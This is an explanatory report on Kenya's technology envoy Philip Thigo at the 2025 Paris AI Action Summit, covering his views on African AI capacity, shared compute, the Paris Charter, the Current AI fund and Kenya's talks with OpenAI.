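# Philip Thigo at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

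## Kenya's delegation in Paris and the record of what Thigo said

Philip Thigo is Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, the official who represents the country abroad on artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital matters. In February 2025 he and William Kabogo, the minister for information and communications technology, led Kenya's delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris. The envoy's post is in the Office of the President and is the first of its kind in Africa, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo*. In TelecomTV's *Kenya’s tech envoy outlines AI strategy for developing nations*, in March 2026, Thigo described the work as negotiating for investment and opportunity as well as for a voice. He said that as the continent's only such envoy, he had to speak about Africa and not just Kenya. In 2023 the United Nations Secretary-General appointed him to the High-Level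 Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of experts on how countries might govern the technology together.

Thigo came to diplomacy from civic technology. His UN Economic and Social Council biography, *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*, credits him with co-founding two government transparency projects, the Budget Tracking Tool and Huduma. With the Kenyan software organisation Ushahidi, he helped create Uchaguzi, a platform for monitoring elections. He later became founding director for Africa at Arizona State University's Thunderbird School of Global Management. Two months before Paris, Nyambura (2024), in *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list*, wrote that he had played a key role in the adoption of the UN's first AI resolution and led the creation of Kenya's first national AI strategy. He was still in post in September 2026, when he spoke about plans for African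 work on AI safety in Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

### The summit

The AI Action Summit met at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France as host and India as co-chair. It was the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings, after Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The series started with safety as its main focus, but the Paris agenda was much broader. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for a wide range of users, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance.

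France divided the preparation into five tracks and put an envoy in charge of each. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* explains what they covered:

- Public Interest AI, under Martin Tisné, dealt with shared datasets, open models and other tools that any state or organisation could reuse.
- Future of Work, under Sana de Courcelles, dealt with the effects of AI on jobs and working conditions, and with better ways of measuring them.
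- Innovation and Culture, under Roxanne Varza, took in the spread of AI through the economy, copyright and the payment of creators, and the environmental cost of the technology.
- Trust in AI, under Guillaume Poupard, covered safety and security, including cyberattacks, the manipulation of information and the voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies.
- Global Governance of AI, under Henri Verdier, looked for ways to coordinate the many international initiatives that already existed. India co-chaired this working group.

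The governance track was clearly relevant to a country like Kenya. The French Presidency counted only seven countries that took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 that took part in none. The organisers presented the Paris summit as a correction to this, and expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from business and civil society.

Monday 10 February was planned as a forum of conferences, round tables and presentations, with time for bilateral meetings. President Emmanuel Macron was to host fellow leaders and a few prominent figures from the AI industry at dinner that evening. Tuesday's main event was a plenary session for heads of state and government, with more than 100 side events elsewhere in the city. A minister or envoy could do a lot of business over the two days without giving a public speech.

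### How Kenya took part

Thigo and Kabogo, a Kenyan minister (Cabinet Secretary, or "CS"), led Kenya's delegation when the summit opened, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*. The outlet also reported that Kenya had helped prepare the summit, along with Mauritania, Senegal, South Africa and Togo, through working groups and steering committees.

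The French Presidency said that more than 700 participants had met regularly in the five preparatory working groups since the summer of 2024. A steering committee of some 40 countries and international institutions met five times and set the general direction. Kenya therefore had a way into the process well before February. It is hard to tell how much Kenya used it, because TechTrendsKE did not report which groups the country joined, who represented it there or what it asked for.

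At a press conference, officials from the Élysée, the French president's office, said that a year of conversations with African countries had inspired a large initiative for "general interest" AI. They expected to announce its first financing that Tuesday. The summit's funding partnership, named Current AI, launched with $400 million. In the remarks that TechTrendsKE carried, the officials spoke of African countries as a group and did not single out a Kenyan proposal. Their account supports the claim that African governments influenced the summit, but it doesn't show how much of that influence was Kenya's.

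Thigo also had an earlier point of contact with the French organisers. CAS Strategies' *Global Action Forum* (2024) describes a one-day meeting that the American consultancy convened with the media network Diplomatic Courier in Washington on 21 October 2024. According to CAS Strategies' *Newsroom*, the meeting was meant to bring decision makers from 12 "Global Majority" countries together around a policy agenda before the Paris summit. (The Global Majority, also called the Global South, is the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.) CAS Strategies listed Thigo as a confirmed speaker alongside Tisné and Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit. *The Global Majority AI Agenda* (Stewart Gloster and Bawa, 2024), the forum's report, was published that December. The consultancy then took the agenda to Paris with an official side event on 11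 February 2025, announced in CAS Strategies' *TECH POLICY POP-UP SERIES* (2025). The speaker list is evidence that Thigo was among the officials who discussed the summit's agenda in advance, but it doesn't show what he told them.

Kenya was also involved in the older safety agenda as the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that cooperate on testing AI models. Other members included France, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Thigo represented Kenya at the network's launch in San Francisco, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. In Paris, Kenya endorsed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) and a shorter charter on AI in the public interest.

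### The missing speech

No video, transcript, programme entry, official post or press quotation of Thigo speaking in Paris between 6 and 11 February 2025 has been found. TechTrendsKE mentioned both Kenyan leaders in its headline and quoted French officials at length, but it did not quote either Kenyan.

Two public sessions covered subjects close to Thigo's work and might have been expected to include him, but no Kenyan was on the panel at the first or among the ministers listed as speaking at the second. On the afternoon of 11 February the Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights organisation, ran a workshop on Africa's part in governing AI and arranged to stream it live. Its *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025) lists a panel of ministers from Egypt and Madagascar, a Tanzanian member of parliament and a senior Moroccan official. The agenda also left 50 minutes for open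 exchange with participants, so others may have spoken. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, held a ministerial session on AI governance on the sidelines of the summit. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025) lists eleven countries whose ministers spoke, six of them African (Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal).

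Much of the discussion about Africa took place in private, which may be one reason the public record is thin. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025) announced a 45-minute closed-door discussion on AI challenges in Africa at the Grand Palais on the first morning. The forum, a French organisation that works on international cooperation, hosted it with the World Economic Forum and the French-African Foundation. The topics were infrastructure, governance and innovation. The next afternoon, ministers from Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries for digital development, held a closed meeting at the Hôtel de la Marine. An invitation-only dinner on disinformation in Africa followed that evening under Chatham House rules, which let guests use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

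The Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program* (2025) later confirmed that all three events went ahead. The organisers named no guests in either text, so there is no basis for placing Thigo or Kabogo at any of the events. The absence of a published speech does not show that Kenya's delegates were silent, since they could have put their case at these events or in bilateral meetings without leaving a public record.

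Thigo represented Kenya at the first Tech Diplomacy Forum, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters, on 18 June 2025, four months after the summit. The two events can be confused because they had similar themes. *Kenya at the Forefront of Global Tech Diplomacy* (2025), by Kenya's delegation to UNESCO, lists global norms for AI, data sovereignty and strategic partnerships. Nothing Thigo said at the forum counts as a contribution to the AI Action Summit.

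### The articles that stand in for it

The closest record of Thigo's position at the summit is a newspaper article that he and Kabogo signed, Nation.Africa's *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (2025), hereafter the Paris article. They wrote it for Kenyan readers on the website of Nation, a Kenyan newspaper group, shortly after the summit, which they call "recently concluded". Kabogo and Thigo explain which agreements Kenya endorsed, say that the country played "a significant role" in the outcomes, and name local relevance, inclusivity and sustainability as the principles that guided its participation.

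The Paris article is good evidence of the position the delegation's two leaders were willing to defend in public straight after the summit, but a much weaker guide to Thigo in particular. The authors write as "we" throughout, sometimes meaning the two of them and sometimes Kenya, and no sentence can be attributed to one of them alone. They quote only Tisné, and not any speech of their own. Any wording in the article may be close to what Thigo said in meetings, or it may have been drafted for the newspaper afterwards.

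Kabogo and Thigo report "a pivotal conversation" during the summit about support for local innovation with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. They write that OpenAI committed itself to working with Kenyan technology hubs and start-ups, but they give no sum, timetable or named partner. This is the most specific exchange in their article, yet they do not state which of them spoke to Altman, or whether both did.

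The Paris article's authors also had an interest in presenting the trip as a success, and at least one detail needs care. The article reports that over 100 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, but the declaration's opening refers to participants from over 100 countries gathering in Paris, which describes attendance. This slip is small, but it is a reason to check the article's larger claims against other documents where they exist.

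*AI Everything Summit Signals a Shift Toward Public Interest* is a better source for Thigo's own reasoning than the Paris article, which is mostly a list of commitments. He published it under his name alone after a technology conference in Abu Dhabi, and in it he argues at some length, mostly about how Africa should take part in building AI. For instance, he objects to the habit of treating Africa's problem as a lack of "capacity", the same language the French officials used to describe what African governments needed.

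It is less certain when Thigo wrote the Abu Dhabi article. He says that the conference ended "earlier today" and that Kenya established its National AI Strategy 2025–2030 "last month". The second remark suggests a date around the start of the strategy's term, but governments draft, publish and launch such documents at different times, and in December 2024 Nyambura was already crediting Thigo with creating the strategy. Thigo does not mention the Paris summit, which would be a little odd in an article on public-interest AI if the summit had just taken place. It therefore seems somewhat more likely that he wrote the article before the summit, though this is a guess. The article is best read as a statement of his views from about the time of the summit, not as a preview of what he said in Paris.

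A third source for Thigo's own words is an interview with Apolitical, a network for public servants. In *Who gets to build AI*, Rutkowska asked him about fair access to AI for poorer countries, and he mentioned the Paris summit only in passing, as one of several recent events where AI investments were announced. Speaking about international meetings in general, he said that inclusivity was the big gap in the conversation about safety and that people avoided the subject because it was political. He did not say which meetings he meant.

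## Thigo's case for African participation in building AI

In the Abu Dhabi article, Thigo objects to the phrase "capacity building", which often comes up in discussions of AI in the Global South and usually means training people and strengthening institutions. He thinks the phrase assumes that Africa's main problem is a lack of skills and that outsiders have to supply them. He calls this "a misdiagnosis". As evidence, he points to what African engineers have already built, such as mobile money and mapping tools for farming and disaster response.

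Thigo says African engineers have the expertise to build AI but are held back by a lack of good data, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), affordable capital and real problems to work on. African countries also struggle to train talented people and to stop them leaving.

The examples support only part of this. Mobile money shows that African engineers can build and run a large, reliable system. It is weaker evidence that they can build machine learning systems, which take different skills, or that many engineers have those skills. Thigo lists the ability to train talent as a bottleneck, so he doesn't deny that skills can be scarce. He argues that training alone would leave a capable engineer with no data, no computer time and no customer.

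His main example is Zindi, a platform that connects African data scientists with practical problems from companies and other organisations. He mentions supply chains, climate risks and health care, and contrasts this work with "theoretical capacity-building workshops". He gives no figures for how many people take part, what they earn or how many of their solutions get used. Zindi addresses only one of the shortages he lists, the lack of real problems. Because the work improves people's skills, it could fairly count as capacity building too.

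Thigo wants African governments to encourage AI development on the continent instead of relying on imports, and to spend on reliable electricity, affordable internet, cloud computing, datasets and research laboratories. He says foreign partners should offer "more than just training", including agreements on sharing data and investment in projects that give innovators fair value. He describes the aim as "co-creation rather than consumption", and says that AI from African communities is more likely to be ethical, relevant and effective. The claim about relevance is the easiest to accept, since local developers will usually know the language and the conditions. He offers no evidence that such AI is more likely to be ethical, and a lender in Nairobi can build an unfair credit model as easily as one abroad.

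### How far the French officials disagreed

When the Paris summit opened, French officials told reporters that the involvement of African countries had "indicated a need to build capacity on AI", according to TechTrendsKE. This sounds like the diagnosis Thigo rejected, though he was writing about a different conference and wasn't answering the French officials.

The officials' other remarks largely match what Thigo asks for. They saw the planned fund for general-interest AI as the key to "opening and diversifying access to AI in African countries". They also wanted to discuss how to bring capital and start-ups to a wider range of countries, and said that each country should have its own companies and technologies. By "capacity" they seem to have meant money and tools as well as courses.

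The remaining difference is over who builds AI. The officials described a French initiative that would finance projects to benefit African states and other countries. Thigo wants Africa "at the table" as an equal participant. A fund could satisfy both sides if African institutions helped decide what it paid for, but the officials did not say in these remarks whether those institutions would have that role.

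African officials also use the language that Thigo dislikes. Before the Global Action Forum in October 2024, the organisers surveyed those due to attend. Stewart Gloster and Bawa report that respondents wanted more influence over AI governance and ways to "bolster capacity-building" at home, through talent development and technical upgrades. Kenya has also sought outside help with skills. Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* reports that the country signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, an American AI company, covering skills, research, safety and public-sector uses. Thigo told TelecomTV that Kenya was training its cabinet in AI, and that schools and universities also needed some form of AI teaching. His objection is therefore strongest when applied to African engineers, and much weaker for civil servants and schoolchildren.

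### Unequal partners and shared compute

In the Apolitical interview with Rutkowska, Thigo said that public-private partnerships in their current form were failing. He argued that a state with a GDP below $100 billion cannot be a real partner to a $3 trillion company, which may also have its home government behind it. He counted the Paris summit among the announcements of "this year", which dates the interview to 2025.

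The company in this example is worth at least thirty times what the country produces in a year. That ratio is only a rough sign of bargaining power, because market value and annual output measure different things. Still, the company has the stronger position because it can walk away from a small market, while the government may have few other suppliers and far fewer specialists to work on the contract.

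Thigo called partnerships with the big companies essential, but he wanted to change their terms. He saw a possible bargain, since the companies want new markets and can train their models on languages such as Kiswahili. He said that governments had designed public-private partnerships for roads and bridges, and that traditional lenders needed "capacity and innovation" to finance technology. He asked for "patient capital" from investors willing to wait years for a profit, as the backers of today's largest technology companies once did.

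Thigo cited a Kenyan dairy project in which, he said, simple computing and data had doubled farmers' income in six months, with an AI model that sends them feedback through WhatsApp. He did not explain how the income gain was measured. Models and compute cost too much for small firms to expand such work, so he asked the leading AI companies to set different prices for entrepreneurs in poorer markets. He also argued that Africa should build cheaper models of its own.

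Cost is also why he thinks countries should share compute. Few can afford large data centres, and he said it made no economic sense for every country to invest in its own. Kenya has clean energy, broadband and a strong technology sector, but not enough computing work to fill a large data centre. If neighbouring countries sent their work there, they could avoid the expense and Kenya could use its advantages.

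Computing work consists mostly of data, and governments may not want theirs to leave the country. To address this, Thigo proposed common rules for moving data across borders and a "sovereign instance" for each country, so that it would keep control wherever the machines were. He compared this kind of sovereignty to an embassy, which is protected ground but doesn't isolate the country that owns it. The plan suits Kenya, an obvious host for the machines, but its neighbours might ask why they should prefer depending on Nairobi to depending on an American company.

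At a roundtable in February 2026, Thigo made the case more bluntly, telling African countries to "Stop competing" over data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). On the same panel, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced the African Compute Initiative, which will share processors and cloud services with researchers across African universities. Sharing computing power for research is probably an easier place to start, since university research raises fewer worries about sovereignty than government records do. In CIO Africa's *Why Africa Must Define Its Own AI future*, Thigo also wanted African countries to pool data and talent.

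### The Global Action Forum's requests

Some of these ideas had reached the French organisers before the summit. Stewart Gloster and Bawa addressed the Global Action Forum's report to Macron's special envoy and made three requests:

- A summit track for Global Majority countries that would cut across the five existing themes, with a panel of speakers from regions such as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.
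- An "AI Investment Infrastructure", meaning a shared pool of money, equipment and training under independent management. Governments and private companies would finance it equally. It would cover connectivity, compute, software licences, hardware manufacturing, energy, data and talent.
- New ways of governing AI, including a body that would bring governments together with companies, experts and civil society. Another body, similar to an AI safety institute, would deal with harms particular to Global Majority countries.

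The organisers kept to their five tracks, so the first request did not succeed in that form.

The requests are not evidence of what Thigo asked for. He was advertised as a speaker, but Stewart Gloster and Bawa name him only in their list of participants, not in their list of speakers and contributors. Still, the discussion overlapped a good deal with his views. Participants pointed out that expensive hardware loses value quickly, agreed that countries should share regional data centres where possible, and worried about trained people moving abroad.

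Stewart Gloster and Bawa emphasized training more than Thigo did in the Abu Dhabi article. Some countries had used up their computing credits on training and had none left for the work itself. Donors had given them access to compute, one of the things Thigo says Africa lacks, but the projects still fell short. The two authors suggested that every support grant be required to include resources for training.

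### Skills, power and connectivity

The wasted credits illustrate, on a small scale, the most serious objection to Thigo's argument, which is that access to data and compute changes little for people without skills, electricity or an internet connection. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which works on entrepreneurship and prosperity, notes that about 600 million Africans have no electricity and argues that compute requires reliable power. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 2% of its data-centre capacity. The Standard's *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future* similarly argues that without power, fast connections, affordable compute and skilled people, AI remains stuck in "isolated pilots".

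Thigo accepts most of this. He gave Rutkowska the same figure for electricity, and said only 24% of people in Eastern Africa and 42% in Kenya were online. He also said the continent lagged behind in the skills an AI economy needs, which seems to conflict with his complaint about capacity building. The two statements are compatible if Africa has excellent engineers but too few of them, while most other people have had little technical education, though Thigo does not say this explicitly in either place.

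Thigo would treat the basics as part of AI policy. In the Rutkowska interview he said that countries needed to invest in them before they could deal with more advanced technology, and that development finance should fund technology the way it funds railways, roads and waterways. Many governments are already short of money, so he also called for fairer credit that would let them build without falling further into debt. This order is sensible, but the work would be slow, and much of it depends on lenders outside Africa.

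An audience member raised the same objection at the February 2026 roundtable, where the figure given was 64% of Africans without internet access. Digital Watch reports that Thigo wanted governments to use AI to speed up development, not just buy it for chatbots. His example was Kenya's use of AI to improve energy distribution and infrastructure. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, was more sceptical, arguing that many problems called for hospitals, teachers' salaries and reliable electricity more than AI.

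Thigo's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Software can help an electricity company decide where to put a power line, but someone still has to pay for the line. Kenya has already run into this limit. *The Tech Ambitions Inside the Africa Forward Summit Declaration* (Ngugi, 2026) links to a report that a $1 billion Microsoft data-centre project in Kenya had stalled over electricity limits. The stalled project complicates the idea of Kenya as a regional host, because Thigo had presented energy as one of the country's strengths and a shortage of computing work as its problem.

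### The position by the Nairobi summit

Days before Kenya and France co-hosted the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi on 11 and 12 May 2026, Thigo (2026) called for a move "from access to capability" in *Leveraging AI for Africa's digital transformation and economic growth*. The Exchange credited the article with setting the tone for the AI agenda. In the Abu Dhabi article, Thigo had used the word "access" for most of what Africa lacked. In the 2026 article, he wrote that access alone was not power, and asked who owned the infrastructure, built the models and set the standards. He described AI as a stack of layers: data, compute, energy, talent, models, uses and governance. He wrote that "sovereignty becomes rhetorical" if any layer is missing.

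No African country is likely to meet that standard alone, and it seems to conflict with Thigo's case for sharing compute. To get around this, he asks for regional infrastructure and defines sovereignty as interdependence. He also returned to the vocabulary he had criticised, calling for partnerships that "build African capacity" and describing talent as "the shortest path to sovereignty". He seemed to accept this language as long as Africans set the terms.

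The Africa Forward Summit's *Round table on AI and digital*, the organisers' plan for the AI session, lists Thigo and Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, as moderators. The organisers presented the session as building on the Paris summit and chose infrastructure, skills and governance as its topics. Moderators mainly manage what other people say, so the role is better evidence of Thigo's standing than of his influence on the outcome.

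The leaders' Nairobi Declaration was close to what Thigo had asked for. According to Ngugi, the signatories committed to a "third path" that would tie Africa to neither American nor Chinese technology. They promised support for African language models, local datasets and regional data centres, though Ngugi warned that this was a long way from working models.

Thigo had wanted "a construction plan" instead of a communiqué, but the sums he could cite afterwards were small. The Citizen reported that at a technology conference in Nairobi the week after the summit, he listed €6 million for broadband, €30 million for start-ups, 50 digital centres and six regional AI clusters. The two sums total €36 million, compared with $1 billion for the stalled Microsoft project.

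Ownership may be even harder to secure than money. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, from the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, describes research in Kenya which suggests that projects for national control can deepen dependence, because they still rely on foreign infrastructure, capital and expertise. Thigo has acknowledged part of this problem. He told investors at the Nairobi conference that Africa was "open for business", but three months later, in Capital FM's *‘Jobs will be lost’* (2026), he called Kenya's reliance on external investment a risk.

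## Public-interest AI, the Paris Charter and Current AI

Public-interest AI was the part of the Paris summit closest to what Thigo wanted for Africa. The term covers data, tools and systems that people build and govern to serve the public rather than mainly to profit their owners. Kenya endorsed two results of this work, a charter of principles and a partnership called Current AI to fund projects.

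### What the Charter asks of its signatories

Ten countries endorsed *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) on 11 February: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*, lists the same countries, and MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025) gives the same total. Kabogo and Thigo were right to say that Kenya had endorsed the charter.

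The signatories observe that the benefits of technology usually go to the most advantaged people and the harms to the most disadvantaged. They agree that nobody should develop or use AI where it is incompatible with international human rights law. Most of the text is about the open public goods and infrastructure they want built, which would offer "an alternative to existing market concentration", meaning a few companies' control over the technology.

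The signatories' most debatable claim is that high-quality data, with proper rules for managing it, is "the main bottleneck" in building AI. They accept that a few companies dominate the supply of computing power, but reject the common assumption that a lack of affordable compute is the main obstacle. They also favour smaller models designed for particular communities, which need less data and compute and do less harm to the environment.

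Tisné made the same argument to Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. Much of the data that could help cure cancer, for example, is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it and could create more, as long as they protected people's privacy.

This argument is strong for countries whose researchers already have computers, but weaker for Africa, where Thigo listed both data and compute as shortages. After the summit, Schoemaker put the number of data centres in Africa at 155 in *Where Are All The People?*, a blog post for the consultancy Caribou. Analysts thought the continent might need 700 to be independent of the large cloud companies. A Kenyan hospital could own valuable records and still have nowhere local to train a model on them. Smaller models would reduce this problem, but hospitals would still need access to computers to train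 them.

The Charter's principles are openness, accountability, and participation with transparency. It notes that the supply of open models depends largely on a few developers' decisions to release part of their work, and it calls for shared standards and tools to give open models wider support. Accountability would come from enforcing existing laws and from independent research and oversight. People affected by AI would help decide how the initiative works.

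The text contains few firm commitments. Each country promised to uphold these values, support a global initiative and identify its own contribution by 30 June 2025. There are no funding amounts, penalties or ways of checking what countries do, so a government could endorse the text without spending anything.

### Current AI and Kenya's pledge

Current AI was meant to put these ideas into practice. Its launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), attributes the initial $400 million to the French government, other governments, philanthropies and companies. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, says the aim is $2.5 billion over five years.

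The other core partners were Google, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. France put in €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, published in July 2026.

Current AI planned to widen access to locally relevant datasets in fields such as health care, education and the media. It also planned to invest in open standards and open-source tools, which anyone can inspect and adapt, and to promote accountability through audits of AI systems, greater transparency and public participation.

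Having Google as a core partner is awkward for a project meant to offer an alternative to market concentration. Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, has said of the backers, "They're not investors, they're funders". That distinction addresses concerns about profit better than concerns about influence, because a funder who expects no return can still decide whether to give again.

Kenya's role is much harder to establish. Current AI listed it as one of nine "country partners", which were all the countries that endorsed the Charter except India. The announcement mentions no Kenyan contribution or seat on a governing body. The label doesn't show what Kenya did, since it also applied to France, which gave €100 million. A footnote to the AI Action Summit's Statement names Kenya among the founding members of a public-interest AI platform, but doesn't explain what membership involved.

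The news report *11 tech bosses back launch of ‘public interest’ AI partnership* (2025) names France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria among the governments that would provide funding, but not Kenya. However, the launch announcement says that Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria had "committed to supporting" the partnership, which does not necessarily mean funding it.

*Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), from Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, announced that the Slovenian government would provide high-performance computing services to the foundation. But Kabogo and Thigo wrote only that Kenya had "pledged to support this initiative".

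Kenya's endorsement was most likely the pledge itself. The French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a briefing from that May, says the ten governments signed a charter committing them to support Current AI. Kenya may have chosen a contribution before the June deadline without announcing it, but the public record shows neither money nor a governance seat. A country with little money to spare could reasonably have offered data instead, especially as the signatories considered data the scarcest resource.

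### The priorities Kabogo and Thigo set out

In the Paris article for Nation.Africa, Kabogo and Thigo explained to Kenyans what these agreements were for. They set out three principles. Local relevance meant designing AI for the needs of Kenyan communities. Inclusivity meant that all Kenyans should benefit, whatever their income or social position. Sustainability meant limiting AI's environmental damage and using AI to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

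Two of these, local relevance and sustainability, closely follow the Charter. Inclusivity is narrower than the Charter's idea of participation, which would also give affected communities a say in how AI serves the public. Kabogo and Thigo mention participation when they summarise the Charter, but their inclusivity principle is about who benefits. This is a little surprising, since Thigo objects elsewhere to treating Africans as consumers of AI that others have designed, and the same objection could apply to treating a Kenyan farmer as the recipient of an app from Nairobi.

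The two authors wanted to use AI to improve access to health care in rural areas, raise farm output and narrow the digital divide, and they also mentioned education. The Charter names none of these uses, so this was Kenya's own interpretation of a fairly abstract text. Current AI had already chosen health care and education as areas for its data work, but its launch announcement did not mention farming.

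The most concrete scheme in the article is a planned partnership with the United Nations Development Programme to use AI in the government's 1,450 hubs. The AI would support entrepreneurs and help marginalised communities get education, health care and financial services. Kabogo and Thigo present this as part of Kenya's wider AI strategy, so it is not a result of the summit.

They promised investment in high-quality datasets, green energy, talent, "Sovereign AI capabilities" and open-source tools, but gave no budget or dates. They did not mention data centres or chips, unless "Sovereign AI capabilities" was meant to include them. They also promised "capacity-building initiatives", the language that Thigo criticised in the Abu Dhabi article. Datasets and open-source tools were also on Current AI's list, so its grants could plausibly fund them, but Kenya would probably have to find other money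 for power and talent.

Their account of the Charter does not mention market concentration, although the power of the largest companies was a main theme of Thigo's interview with Rutkowska. They may have left it out because the account appeared in a newspaper article announcing cooperation with OpenAI.

### What Current AI has paid for

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the summit. The Next Web reports that it gave $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. This is less than 1% of the $400 million. The projects included datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and software for auditing AI systems.

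Some of the money therefore reached Kenya. The Next Web doesn't name the recipients, but the language project closely resembles the work of Masakhane, a network that develops AI for African languages. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) describes a January 2026 call for researchers, start-ups and community groups to build datasets in 50 languages. The Masakhane Research Foundation is based in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, so it is a likely recipient, though this is an inference.

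If so, Current AI joined work that other donors were already financing. Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian development funders FCDO and IDRC supported the January call. The Gates Foundation's grant record *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists an award of almost $5 million for African language models and tools, more than Current AI's whole first round. Microsoft has also run a programme with Google.org, the Gates Foundation and Masakhane that provides funding and compute for African-language projects. One of its awards went to a World Health Organization project in Kenya that will help health tools work in Kiswahili and nine other languages.

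Kenya's status as a country partner probably made little difference to the grant. Organisations in Lebanon and Brazil, which were not country partners, received money in the same round. A Kenyan language organisation might well have qualified even if its government had never signed the Charter.

Bdeir rejected the idea that the grants were too small, saying that "Scale is not always the measure". She has a point about language data, where a small project that has a community's consent may be worth more than a large one that doesn't. She also said that no grantee had fully worked out who should own the data. But the case for a $2.5 billion fund depends on scale, and by that measure the fund started slowly.

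Current AI has also built technology itself, including Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device made with the Indian government's language unit that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. The design is open, so an African group could in principle adapt it for places with poor connections. In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks. A deal with the Japanese company Sakana AI covers open technology for Japanese and for Global South communities that the largest models serve badly.

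None of these products was made specifically for Kenya. Soon after the summit, Schoemaker called the fund a hopeful sign but wanted evidence that it could change the direction of AI development more widely. By July 2026 the fund had working products and a first set of grants, which is too little to tell whether it can.

### The conversation with Sam Altman

Kabogo and Thigo's other large claim in the Paris article was that OpenAI had "committed" to giving Kenyan hubs and start-ups better access to AI tools, helping to develop talent and expanding products suited to Africa.

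In June 2026 President William Ruto met Altman at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya pursues OpenAI partnership*, they discussed AI education, digital skills and hosting Eastern Africa's first OpenAI Academy in Nairobi. Ruto called this "potential collaboration", and the two sides had not signed a formal agreement. The University of Lagos in Nigeria already hosted an OpenAI Academy.

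"Committed" was probably too strong a word for what Altman had offered. Developing talent was part of the reported commitment in February 2025, but sixteen months later the president was still presenting cooperation on skills as something to explore. ITWeb Africa did not mention any OpenAI project in Kenya that had followed from the Paris conversation. The talks don't prove that OpenAI broke a promise, because an academy is not quite what Kabogo and Thigo had described. The company could also have helped some Kenyan start-ups without publicity.

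OpenAI may also have had little reason to hurry, since it already had much of the Kenyan market. That weakens the bargain Thigo had in mind. ITWeb Africa cites a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they used AI tools, and it ranks the country among the heaviest users of ChatGPT.

TechCabal's *What Ruto’s meeting with Sam Altman tells us about Kenya’s AI ambitions* criticised the announcement, arguing that Kenya "celebrates conversations as though they were investments". Ruto had given no investment figure, agreement or timetable. The article accepts that Kenya needs more engineers and researchers, but points out that training is cheaper than building data centres and lets governments look active without spending public money. Training also benefits OpenAI, because developers who learn on its models may keep using them. TechCabal expects the biggest gains to go to countries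 that own computing infrastructure, finance research and keep the intellectual property, which is close to Thigo's view.

The criticism fits the Paris article's account of OpenAI well, but it is too harsh for Kenya as a whole. Current AI's grant and the funding for Masakhane were real money. In August 2026 the foundation behind the Masakhane award committed about $3.7 million over 35 months to help Kenyan health workers use AI in primary care, according to the Gates Foundation's *AMREF Health Africa* (2026). Kabogo and Thigo had named health care as one of their priorities. Kenya and Anthropic at least signed their joint declaration, although it is not an investment either.

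Most of this money, however, came from foundations and went to non-profit organisations with their own records of work. There is no sign that the Altman conversation led to any of it, and only the Current AI grant is clearly linked to the Paris summit.

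## The summit declaration and the move away from frontier safety

Kenya also endorsed the summit's main declaration, the Statement, which is broader and vaguer than the Charter. It applies only to civil uses of AI and lists six priorities. In the Nation.Africa article, Kabogo and Thigo told Kenyan readers about four of them. The table compares their list with the official text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

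| Priority in the Statement | Kabogo and Thigo's version |
|---|---|
| Making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides | Present; they add "particularly in developing countries" |
| AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | Present, but only as "open, transparent and ethical"; they add a focus on human rights |
| Good conditions for innovation, without market concentration | Absent |
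| AI that improves work and brings sustainable growth | Present |
| AI that is sustainable for people and the planet | Present; they mention AI's environmental impact |
| More international cooperation, to coordinate governance | Absent |

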